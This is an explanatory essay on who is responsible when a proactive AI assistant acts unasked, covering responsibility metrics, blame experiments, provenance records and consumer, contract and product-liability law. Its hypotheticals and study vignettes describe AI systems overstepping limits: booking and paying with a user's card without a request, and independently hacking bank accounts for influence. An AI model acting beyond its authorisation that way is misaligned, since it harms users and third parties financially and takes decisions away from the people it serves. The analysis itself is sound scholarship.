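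One sensible rule is that users are responsible for what they request, and providers for what their systems start unasked. A request is good evidence that the user had some control and knew roughly what would happen, and the lack of one is evidence that they didn't. The rule would also give providers a reason to be careful about letting a system act without a request.

But a request is only evidence of who is responsible. If Nadia asks her assistant to accept Tom's invitation and it sends the acceptance to every client she has, she acted first, but the provider is at fault. MJ Rathbun's owner says they never requested an attack, but is still more to blame for it than anyone else. A provider could also exploit the rule by having the assistant ask Nadia a hurried question, so that her "yes" counts as a request. And if the assistant read a warning about a gas leak in her building and did nothing,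 nobody would be responsible under the rule, because the assistant hadn't acted.

The principle is therefore useful only as a first guess. When Tom learns that the assistant accepted his invitation without being asked, he should first ask why its provider let it do that. He has a complaint against Nadia if she knew it made such mistakes and could easily have stopped it.

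## How much of an outcome is credited to the person and to the system

Whether Tom should complain to Nadia or to the provider depends partly on their causal responsibility, meaning how much each contributed to his wasted afternoon. Engineers have tried to calculate such contributions, and psychologists have asked people to judge them.

### The uncertainty that the system leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a formula for cases where a system gives advice and a person decides. The formula uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when every possible outcome is equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

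If X is the person's choice and Y is the system's output, the person's share is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the person's choice, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the system's output is known. The person's share is 0 if the output always determines the choice and 1 if the output has no bearing on it.

Suppose the assistant proposes accepting half of Nadia's invitations and declining the other half, and she makes the final decision on each. Her choice then has an entropy of 1 bit. If she departs from the proposal 10 per cent of the time, whichever way it goes, the remaining entropy is

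−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

so her share is about 0.47. If she departs from it 1 per cent of the time, her share is about 0.08. The share is therefore not the proportion of decisions she changed. She can overrule one proposal in ten and still get credit for almost half of the outcome.

The formula also gives some odd results, because it measures how independent Nadia's choices are of the system, not how much thought she puts into them. If she tossed a coin for every invitation, her share would be 1. If she always did the opposite of what the assistant proposed, her share would be 0, because the proposal would still determine her choice.

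### Calculated, measured and felt shares

In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by making the overlap much larger. An aid showed a red light for items it classed as defective and a green light for the rest. Each student worked with a good aid, which was right 87 per cent of the time, and a poor one, which was right 69 per cent.

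The researchers calculated what share an ideally rational person would have, measured the students' actual share from their choices, and asked them to rate their own contribution:

| Task and aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, poor aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, good aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, poor aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
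| Easy task, good aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest discrepancy is in the second row, where students with a hard task and a good aid kept almost half of the decision for themselves when they should have left nearly all of it to the aid. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light, so a larger human share can make the results worse.

A second experiment gave 30 other students the hard task and two aids that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. The researchers set one aid to flag almost anything suspicious, so it caught 99.6 per cent of defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of good ones. The students' calculated share was 12 per cent with the ordinary aid and 73 per cent with the oversensitive one. Their measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent, and they also felt they had contributed more with the oversensitive aid. So even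 if Nadia's assistant predicts her wishes very well, she should decide more for herself if its provider weighs mistakes differently than she does.

Across both experiments, participants' ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with their measured share. But the students seem to have based their ratings more on how good the aid looked than on what they had done. They also rated whether a human using the aid "remains responsible". For the good aid, students with the hard task gave this 4.3 out of 7, although they had rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of ratings and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The gap between the original ratings may still be meaningful, because people can consider someone responsible for a decision even if that person contributed little to it.

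### When the system chooses what reaches the person

The students in both experiments saw every item, but a proactive assistant also decides which matters to show its user. Suppose Nadia's assistant answers 80 of every 100 invitations by itself and brings her the other 20, and she decides against its proposal for 10 per cent of those. If acceptances and refusals are equally common throughout, her share is 0.47 for the invitations she sees but only about 0.09 for all 100. A provider could truthfully advertise the 0.47, although it leaves out the 80 invitations the assistant answered by itself.

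Even the second figure leaves a lot out. It counts every invitation equally, so it would be the same if the assistant showed Nadia 20 lunch invitations and answered all her clients without her. It also omits anything the assistant overlooked and nobody answered. It credits the system with output that depends partly on earlier decisions by Nadia and the provider. Douer and Meyer say that a person's share is particularly hard to determine in mixed-initiative systems.

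The calculation is simple when a system acts alone. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) puts the driver's comparative contribution at zero when a car makes an emergency stop by itself. By the same reasoning, Nadia contributed nothing to the acceptance that Tom received. This is true of sending the message, but the calculation leaves out her decision to let the assistant write to clients.

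The same paper proposes two scores for single events in which the person made the final choice. The first measures whether the information behind the choice came mainly from the system or from the person. If the assistant had asked Nadia about Thursday and she had remembered the school run, her score would have been close to 1, because her knowledge would have determined her choice.

The second score measures how reasonable the choice was. It equals e^(U − U*), where U is the expected utility of the chosen act and U* is that of the best act available. An act 0.5 worse than the best one scores about 0.61. But multiplying all the utilities by 100 makes the same act 50 worse, and its score drops almost to zero. The score therefore means little until people agree on a scale, whereas Horvitz's thresholds are the same on any scale.

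### What would have happened otherwise

Another approach compares what someone did with what they could have done instead. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on chance. Changing one equation and recalculating the rest gives the likely result of a different act. They score an act a against an alternative a′ by how much it raised the probability of harm:

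δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)}

Suppose 15 per cent of the assistant's bookings are unwanted when it accepts without asking, and 3 per cent when it asks first. Accepting without asking then scores 0.12. Compared instead with Nadia answering her own email in a hurry and getting 10 per cent wrong, it scores 0.05. The score depends heavily on the alternative chosen, and a provider would presumably prefer the second comparison. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also reduce the score when the act made decisions easier.

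The two approaches can give opposite answers about the same behaviour. If Nadia taps "yes" to every proposal without reading it, her entropy share is zero. But an unwanted booking is more likely than if she had read the proposals, so she bears some responsibility under the counterfactual measure. The entropy measure better shows whether her presence makes any difference, and the counterfactual measure better shows whether she should have acted differently.

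Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also have a rule for individual mistakes, which covers the system's choice of which cases to refer to a person. If the system referred a case to a person who could not have got it right even without the system, that person is responsible. If the system handled the case itself, the system and whoever designed its method of referring cases are responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake.

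Under this rule, the assistant and its provider are responsible for the missed meeting whether or not Nadia would have remembered the school run. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin admit that this may seem odd when asking would have changed nothing. They justify it on the grounds that a responsible AI system should, among other things, always consider whether to ask. The rule therefore adds a moral standard to the causal measure. It also gives providers a reason to have the assistant ask about everything, as does a rule that makes users responsible for whatever they request.

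### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments on how people in Britain and the United States judge harm involving an AI system. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee the harm (67.9 against 38.1).

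Brown did make a request, however, so this doesn't show how people judge a system that moves first. The second experiment comes closer. About 160 people each read one of three versions of the story:

| What Brown did | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Told it to make money by hacking the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Asked it to make money quickly | 74 | 50 |
| Mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, but asked for nothing | 73 | 49 |

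Removing the request made almost no difference. Participants seem to have cared much more about who chose the crime than about who started the task.

Two details make the third version an imperfect test of initiative. Brown had told the system what he wanted, which some readers may have taken as a hint. The system also hacked the bank to gain influence for itself, a more sinister motive than following a vague request too eagerly. These details could have pushed the blame in opposite directions. A version in which the user had said nothing about the matter would be closer to Nadia's case. Carro and Lagnado included the conversation because participants would otherwise have had no human contribution to judge.

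The third experiment reversed the roles. When the AI told a person to hack the bank and the person obeyed, participants rated the person's blame at about 87 and the AI's at 57. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, they rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at about 26. People therefore blamed a human more than an AI for making the same choice, and also for making the same innocent request.

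The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system despite finding in tests that it could attack banks. Participants blamed Brown more than the developer but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. In the other version, Brown made the innocent request and left the system unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer and the AI as similarly strong causes. Compared with the second experiment, adding the developer lowered the ratings for Brown but hardly affected those for the AI.

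The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. After the innocent request, the blame rating was 79 for the tool, 70 for the model and only 28 for Brown. Brown's rating was 50 when the story described a single system, although he had done the same thing. If this holds outside the laboratory, a company could change how much people blame its users just by describing its product as several components.

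Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI chose the means. But Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with whether anyone *deserves* blame, which a survey of whom people blame can't settle. The developers in these stories had also been reckless or careless, so there was someone to blame.

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people judged a legal decision in which the AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, the average responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. People still held the human partly responsible when the AI played a large part.

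### The feeling of having done something

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* notes that the sense of agency is linked to feelings of responsibility and regret. A user who lacks it may be slower to correct or apologise for what an assistant did.

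Researchers can measure people's sense of agency by asking how far they felt they caused something. They can also measure *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Alan Blackwell's lecture slides on mixed-initiative interaction (2021) describe two ways to do this. In one, people watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they acted or when the effect occurred. In the other, they estimate the interval between the action and the effect. A shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

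Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people steer a simulated aircraft away from other traffic at four levels of automation. At the first level, the participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. The computer chose the heading at the second level, also entered it at the third, and did everything at the fourth while the participant watched. As automation increased from one level to the next, participants felt less responsible for causing the manoeuvre and gave longer estimates of the time between engaging the command and seeing the result.

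Participants pressed the same button at each of the first three levels, but the press felt less like their own doing when the computer had made the decision. Approving a draft may likewise give Nadia little sense that she accepted the meeting. The fully automatic level is harder to compare because participants took no action themselves, so they started timing from a light and a sound instead.

Software may be able to help people a little without reducing their sense of agency. Blackwell's slides report an experiment in which software pulled the cursor towards a target as 24 people tried to hit it. As measured by binding, mild help left their sense of agency unchanged, but medium help reduced it.

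Whether the person or the system leads also matters in writing tasks. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI's questions than when they wrote the replies themselves or told the AI what to write.

Predictable timing may soften the effect. In Yu and Blackwell's *Effects of Timing on Users’ Agency during Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2017), 22 people had to remember shapes that appeared on a screen. They felt most in control when they clicked through the shapes at their own pace, less when the software set a steady pace, and least when it showed the shapes at irregular times. The first result is unsurprising, because the question was about who controlled the pace. The difference between steady and irregular timing is more informative, because the software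 set the pace in both cases. Nadia might feel more in control if her assistant raised its questions at five every day.

Feeling in control doesn't guarantee good decisions. Yu, Blackwell and Cross (2023), in *Perception of rhythmic agency for conversational labeling*, found that well-chosen rhythms also improved people's sense of agency when they labelled data with a system's help. But according to Blackwell's slides, people who set their own pace rejected more of the system's correct suggestions. Like Douer and Meyer's students with the hard task, they made more of the decision themselves than was good for the result.

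There is some doubt about the binding measure. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, found that under some conditions binding weakened as people learned a task, although people often assume that agency grows with skill. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding matched the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. Ratings are therefore safer evidence here, but *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they aren't. Similarly, Nadia's feeling that she had nothing to do with the booking is weak evidence about whether she did.

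### Records of who contributed what

A record made at the time is better evidence. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents should produce *provenance*, a traceable record of how an outcome came about and who supplied each part. Activity logs already help users keep track of their agents, but provenance would also have to show what the provider, the makers of add-on tools and the user each contributed.

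Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's relevant decisions were removed and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe the second probability directly, but investigators could estimate it from records of the agent's steps, tool use and permissions, or by replaying the episode with one decision changed.

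In a replay of Monday, the clash that led to the missed meeting would probably not happen if the school run were in the calendar, if the assistant had to ask before accepting, or if Tom proposed a different time. Nadia, the provider and Tom therefore each have a contribution close to 1. These contributions can add up to far more than 1, and they don't show who is to blame. Tom's is as large as anyone's, but he had no reason to think that three o'clock was a bad time.

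Hu and colleagues therefore add a second condition. A party's responsibility is proportional to its causal contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example by setting standards or paying compensation. This removes Tom from the list. But the condition is all or nothing, so it treats a provider that has seen thousands of double bookings the same as a user who vaguely knows that software makes mistakes.

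A small causal share doesn't by itself excuse someone. Douer and Meyer describe a weapons operator in an isolated room who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The operator has no other information, so their share is practically zero. If the operator could have checked the target and didn't, their share would be just as small, but they would deserve blame. If no check was possible, blaming them would put them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The difference has to come from what the operator could and should have done.

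Records can help establish that difference. In the keyboard sale, a good record would include the exact wording Robb saw when he chose "always", the address he typed, and what led Muse to write "Yep I'm here!". Replaying the sale with his permission removed would probably show that the permission was necessary for the outcome. The wording on the screen would be better evidence of whether he could have foreseen that outcome.

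Hu and colleagues also tested programs that read an agent's steps so far and predict whether it will fail. On four sets of agent tasks, the trained programs did much better than chance, so a system might be able to stop an agent before it did harm. But a warning sign may not be the cause of the failure. On a web-browsing test, an early return to the homepage was one of the strongest warning signs, yet an agent may go back there because something has already gone wrong. Hu and colleagues use other warning signs to assign responsibility to a tool's developer or a platform's operator, but this also requires a judgement about what each should have prevented.

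Keeping such records costs money, which may favour large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of records does. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a small developer pay for the records. Detailed records would also preserve messages from people like Tom, who never agreed to have their messages kept.

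## Who is legally liable

Unless the law makes someone else pay for a loss, it stays with whoever suffered it first. Suppose Nadia's sister emails that the family ought to come to the coast at half-term. Nadia's assistant finds a cottage, pays the owner, Owen, £400 with her stored card for a non-refundable stay, and tells her the next morning. She hadn't asked for a cottage, and her son has a swimming gala that weekend.

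Nadia has two ways to avoid bearing the loss. She can argue that the booking doesn't bind her, so Owen has to return the money. If that fails, she can try to recover £400 from the company that provides the assistant.

### Whether the booking binds Nadia

If a human secretary had booked the cottage, the booking would bind Nadia only if she had permitted it or had led Owen to believe that she had. Otherwise Nadia would owe Owen nothing, but he could sue the secretary for wrongly claiming to act for her.

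Software can't take the secretary's place. An AI system has no legal personality, as Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains, so it can't make its own contracts or pay damages. If the booking doesn't bind Nadia, Owen has nobody else to sue unless a court lets him pursue the provider.

American lawmakers dealt with automated contracts in the 1990s by treating the software as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A user therefore can't escape a booking her software made just by proving that she was asleep at the time.

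Nadia can still argue that the assistant's act wasn't hers. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Section 9 of the model law attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary includes acts of the person's electronic agent. It says this keeps responsibility with the person "operating or programming the machine". In 1999, one company often did both, such as a wholesaler with its own ordering system. Nadia's provider programs her assistant, and she operates it only in a loose sense.

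The drafters assumed that an electronic agent would stay within its preset programming. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that acted autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Courts have usually enforced contracts made by older software, even when nobody consciously intended them. In 1972, a federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault, while no person was following the trades. Singapore's highest court asked whether the programmer on the side that profited had known that the other side would be trading by mistake. He hadn't, so the trades stood.

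That reasoning is harder to apply to the cottage, because nobody who built Nadia's assistant was thinking about her half-term. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it made sense to ask what the programmer had in mind.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law addressed unexpected acts in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries are free to adopt. Under that model law, the other party can't rely on an automated act if the person it is legally attributed to could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that this person didn't expect it. Owen received an ordinary booking at his usual price, so he could keep Nadia's money even under this rule. If the assistant had booked his cottage for 300 nights, he should have asked her whether she meant it.

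Some sellers try to settle who is liable in their terms of service. *AI Liability 2026* (2026), a post by the marketing agency Davies Meyer, quotes a clause that the American retailer Target added in March. Under the clause, if a customer authorises an AI agent to act for them, the agent's transactions "are considered authorized by" the customer. Unity, which sells tools for making video games, likewise holds account owners responsible for any AI agent that buys through their accounts.

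A clause like this has some force if Nadia accepted it herself when she opened an account. If the assistant also opened the account, the seller's argument is circular, because an agent with no authority to buy has no authority to accept terms about its purchases.

Owen still has the better case. Nadia installed the assistant and gave it a card, and Owen couldn't have known that she hadn't asked for the cottage. If courts let buyers cancel whenever their software misjudged what they wanted, sellers would have to check every automated order with a person or refuse them all.

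### Cancelling the purchase or reversing the payment

Nadia might not need to dispute the contract if she could cancel it. Under British rules on distance selling, a consumer who buys goods online from a business can usually return them within 14 days for any reason, but the rules make an exception for accommodation on specific dates. She could usually return a kettle she hadn't asked for, but she can't use these rules to recover the £400 for the cottage.

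Nadia could also ask her bank for a refund. British banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove authorisation. But she gave the assistant her card details, and the bank will argue that this authorised the payment. Under the stricter American rules for debit cards, a consumer who gives another person a card or access code is generally liable for that person's payments until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Nadia could argue that this rule doesn't cover software because it was written with people in mind, but the reason for it seems to apply equally well.

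Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that, according to the consumer group Which?, nobody yet knows whether two further protections, chargeback and Section 75, would apply to purchases made through an AI platform. Chargeback is the card networks' own procedure for reversing payments. Section 75 lets a customer claim from the credit card company for purchases costing between £100 and £30,000, but only if the seller broke the contract or misled the customer. Owen did neither, because his cottage is available and as described. Section 75 therefore wouldn't help Nadia even if it covered purchases made through AI platforms.

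A spending limit would have been more useful. Media Drum World describes a test in which an AI agent bought pizzas from Papa John's without using a card, as part of a regulated trial scheme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. The agent's mandate, agreed with Lloyds Bank, limited how much it could spend per purchase and per month. Muse pays with the user's bank card, which has no such limits. If Nadia's assistant had been limited to £100 per purchase, it couldn't have paid for the cottage, and nobody would need to work out whose act the booking was.

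### What the provider owes its user

If Owen keeps the money, Nadia's best remaining claim is against the provider, and it depends first on the terms she accepted when she signed up. Meta's American terms make users responsible for what Muse does. Its terms for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought, go further. They make users solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions, according to AINews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

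Few users are likely to know this. Birhane (2026) studied the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's viewpoint and notes that people don't understand such terms well, even though the terms are legally binding.

British law limits what a provider can achieve with these terms. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that contracts to provide a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't contract out of that duty. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published draft guidance on unfair terms in January 2026. Mondaq's *The CMA's New (Draft) Guidance On Unfair Terms* (2026) summarises the CMA's position that a clause limiting consumers' statutory rights, including one that caps compensation at the price paid, is either banned outright or subject to a strict test of fairness.

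Meta had to take account of this when it launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026. *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Meta changed its terms after several weeks of discussions "to make them fairer for consumers", but doesn't list the changes. According to Media Drum World, citing WIRED, one change requires Meta to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. The same terms warn that Muse's output can be inaccurate and that Muse may not complete actions as intended.

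The new wording probably adds little to the rights British users already had by statute. It may still help, because users who are told they are responsible for everything the agent does may never complain.

Reasonable care is a standard for how a provider works, and a careful provider can still produce a bad result. Nadia would have to show that her provider did something a careful one wouldn't have done. She could point out that it could have blocked unapproved purchases instead of relying on the model to ask for approval.

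Nadia would have an easier claim if the assistant were Muse, because Meta has promised British users that every purchase needs their approval. Under the 2015 Act, what a business tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to sign up. If Nadia relied on that promise, she would only have to prove that Muse paid without asking, not that Meta was careless. The CMA also expects an agent's marketing to match its terms and behaviour, and the terms to contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

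Her claim would be much weaker if she had tapped "yes" without reading the prompt. Meta would have kept its promise, and she would have to argue that the prompt was misleading, for example because it showed a picture of the cottage and left out that the booking was non-refundable.

For a poor service, the Act provides for a repeat performance or a price reduction, neither of which is worth much if the assistant was free. To recover the £400, Nadia must claim damages and show that the provider's breach of contract caused the loss and that a loss of that kind was foreseeable. An unrequested purchase seems a foreseeable result of letting an agent use a card.

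If she had used the assistant mainly for work, she would lose most of these protections, because the Act defines a consumer as an individual acting mainly outside their trade or profession. Businesses can face much harsher terms. The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) describes terms, planned for October, that would have made Meta's business customers entirely responsible for AI errors. The CMA reports that Meta paused the terms on 28 October. It is now investigating them over Meta's use of publishers' content, not over who pays for errors.

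A company with enough bargaining power can negotiate terms with its supplier. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) advises businesses to agree in advance who pays if an agent exceeds its permissions, or if the supplier switches on a new ability without approval. It also advises them to specify which records of the user's instructions and the agent's actions each side can see. Nadia would need the same records to prove that she never asked for a cottage, but a consumer can't negotiate for them.

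Few people would sue over £400, so regulators matter more here than the size of the loss suggests. Several of them commented on personal agents when Muse arrived:

- The FCA warned that a company can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). It also told users to find out what protection, if any, they would have if something went wrong.
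- The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, holds Meta responsible for Muse's compliance with that law. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), it announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting.
- The CMA promised to keep reviewing how Muse works in practice and set up a form on which people can report problems with agents.

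These statements leave open who would pay for the cottage. The FCA had also wanted to see how Muse behaved with ordinary consumers. Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, a Swedish report based on WIRED's, describes the regulator's concern that people who didn't understand the technology well might not foresee the results of their instructions. Meta declined the FCA's suggested joint test. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only a month earlier.

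### Agents that businesses run

The law is clearer when a business uses an agent to deal with its customers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

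In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, after its chatbot misstated a policy. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, which the airline had to take reasonable care to keep accurate. The correct policy appeared on another page, but Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

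The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered Moffatt's question. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on his having asked. If the chatbot had messaged him about the refund unprompted, Air Canada would have been at least as responsible for the accuracy of its website, and it would have had more choice about whether to raise the subject.

The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) follows the same approach. A business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The CMA expects businesses to test their agents, check them regularly and correct problems quickly. It can fine businesses that break consumer law up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

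Media Drum World points out that the guidance doesn't directly settle what happens when a consumer's own assistant misreads instructions. It therefore doesn't directly settle Nadia's dispute with Owen. But one of the CMA's examples is a price-comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and then finds them deals. The provider of Nadia's assistant similarly supplies an agent to work for her, so the same principle should make the provider answerable to her for how the assistant treats her.

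It can be hard to tell whether an agent works for the shop or for the shopper. CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes Amazon's "Buy for Me", which lets American customers buy products from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon. Amazon runs the agent, the customer gives the order, and a third company supplies the goods. If such an agent began buying things unasked, the customer could reasonably compare it to an Amazon employee placing an order in the customer's name.

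### Negligence and defective products

Owen and Tom never accepted the provider's terms, so they can't sue for breach of them. They could try suing for negligence, but they would have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care, failed to take that care, and so caused their loss.

A negligence claim for purely financial losses would probably fail. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for lost money unless the loss results from injury or property damage, and American courts apply a similar rule. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen digging up a road cut the power to a metal factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches that it couldn't start. Judges worry that without such a limit, one careless act could produce endless claims.

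The main exception applies when someone takes on responsibility for another person's affairs, or gives them information that they reasonably rely on, as Air Canada did with Moffatt. The exception might cover Nadia, because the provider offered to manage her bookings. It is less likely to cover Tom, who lost an afternoon, or Usman, who drove half an hour to buy a keyboard, because neither had been the provider's customer.

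Under product liability law, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and caused damage. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 takes this approach, but Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the Act's rules as hard to apply to AI. Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind, so it may not cover software that customers use over the internet.

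The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product even if it runs on the provider's servers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old rules, although a substantial update can count as a new release. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability in their terms.

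None of this would help Nadia with the cottage, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

| What the assistant does | Could she claim? |
|---|---|
| Turns off her heating in January, so that the pipes burst and flood her home | Yes, for damage to property |
| Cancels a repeat prescription, and she falls ill | Yes, for personal injury |
| Deletes her family photographs | Yes, for the loss of data |
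| Deletes drawings that belong to her work | No, because it excludes data used for professional purposes |
| Books the cottage | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Gives her home address to a stranger | No, because a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself |

In the first three rows, she would still have to show that the assistant was defective. People have reported Muse making mistakes like those in the last two rows. For an agent that mostly handles email and shopping, the directive therefore covers the rarer, more serious losses but leaves out the most likely ones. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

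### When a car asks its driver to take over

Self-driving cars also share control with a person, and Parliament set a precise rule for the handover in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, each authorised self-driving car has a company that answers to the regulator for how it drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". If that person needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" with a time limit.

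| Stage | Who answers for the driving | A similar rule for Nadia's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-driving starts | The driver | Nadia answers for bookings she makes herself |
| While the car drives itself | The company. The user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how the car drives | The provider answers for what the assistant does unasked |
| After the demand, while time remains | Still the company, unless the person takes control sooner | The provider still answers while Nadia has the question in front of her |
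| After the person takes control, or time runs out | The person | Nadia answers for what she knowingly approves |

The user-in-charge keeps some duties throughout, such as making sure the car is insured. The rule also depends on a fair demand, which the person must be able to notice and understand, with enough time to get ready. If nobody responds, the car must still be able to handle the situation safely, for example by stopping.

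Nadia's assistant would need similar safeguards. If she doesn't respond, the equivalent of stopping the car is usually to book nothing. An assistant that announces it will book the cottage at noon unless she objects does the opposite, because her silence leads to a booking that costs money. Doing nothing isn't always safe, though, since an assistant that does nothing about a burst pipe may let the flat flood.

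A driver who takes the wheel can look at the road, but Nadia may know only what she read in the assistant's prompt. Holding her to her approval would be fairer if the prompt had shown the price, the dates and the lack of a refund.

The 2024 Act deals mainly with regulation and criminal offences. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for injury and damage. When a car driving itself causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether a sensor or a software update caused the crash. Like the EU directive, the 2018 Act doesn't cover purely financial losses. The government has said it aims to have the full system under the 2024 Act working in the second half of 2027.

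### Where the loss should fall

In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would give people like Owen and Tom someone to sue. The Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer and was not law as of 4 December. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

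The third party could then pursue the developer when an agent acts without authority, roughly as it could have pursued the human secretary. This wouldn't help Nadia if "third parties" excludes users, as the phrase suggests. A court would also have to decide whose intention counts. Nadia didn't intend to rent a cottage, but the developer may well have intended its model to find and book holidays. If only the developer's intention mattered, an unwanted booking might not count as unintended.

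One argument for making the provider pay is that it controls what the assistant does unasked. The provider can also spread the cost across its users. If one user in 10,000 gets an unwanted £400 booking each year, refunding all of them costs 4p per user a year. A provider that has to pay will also try harder to prevent such bookings.

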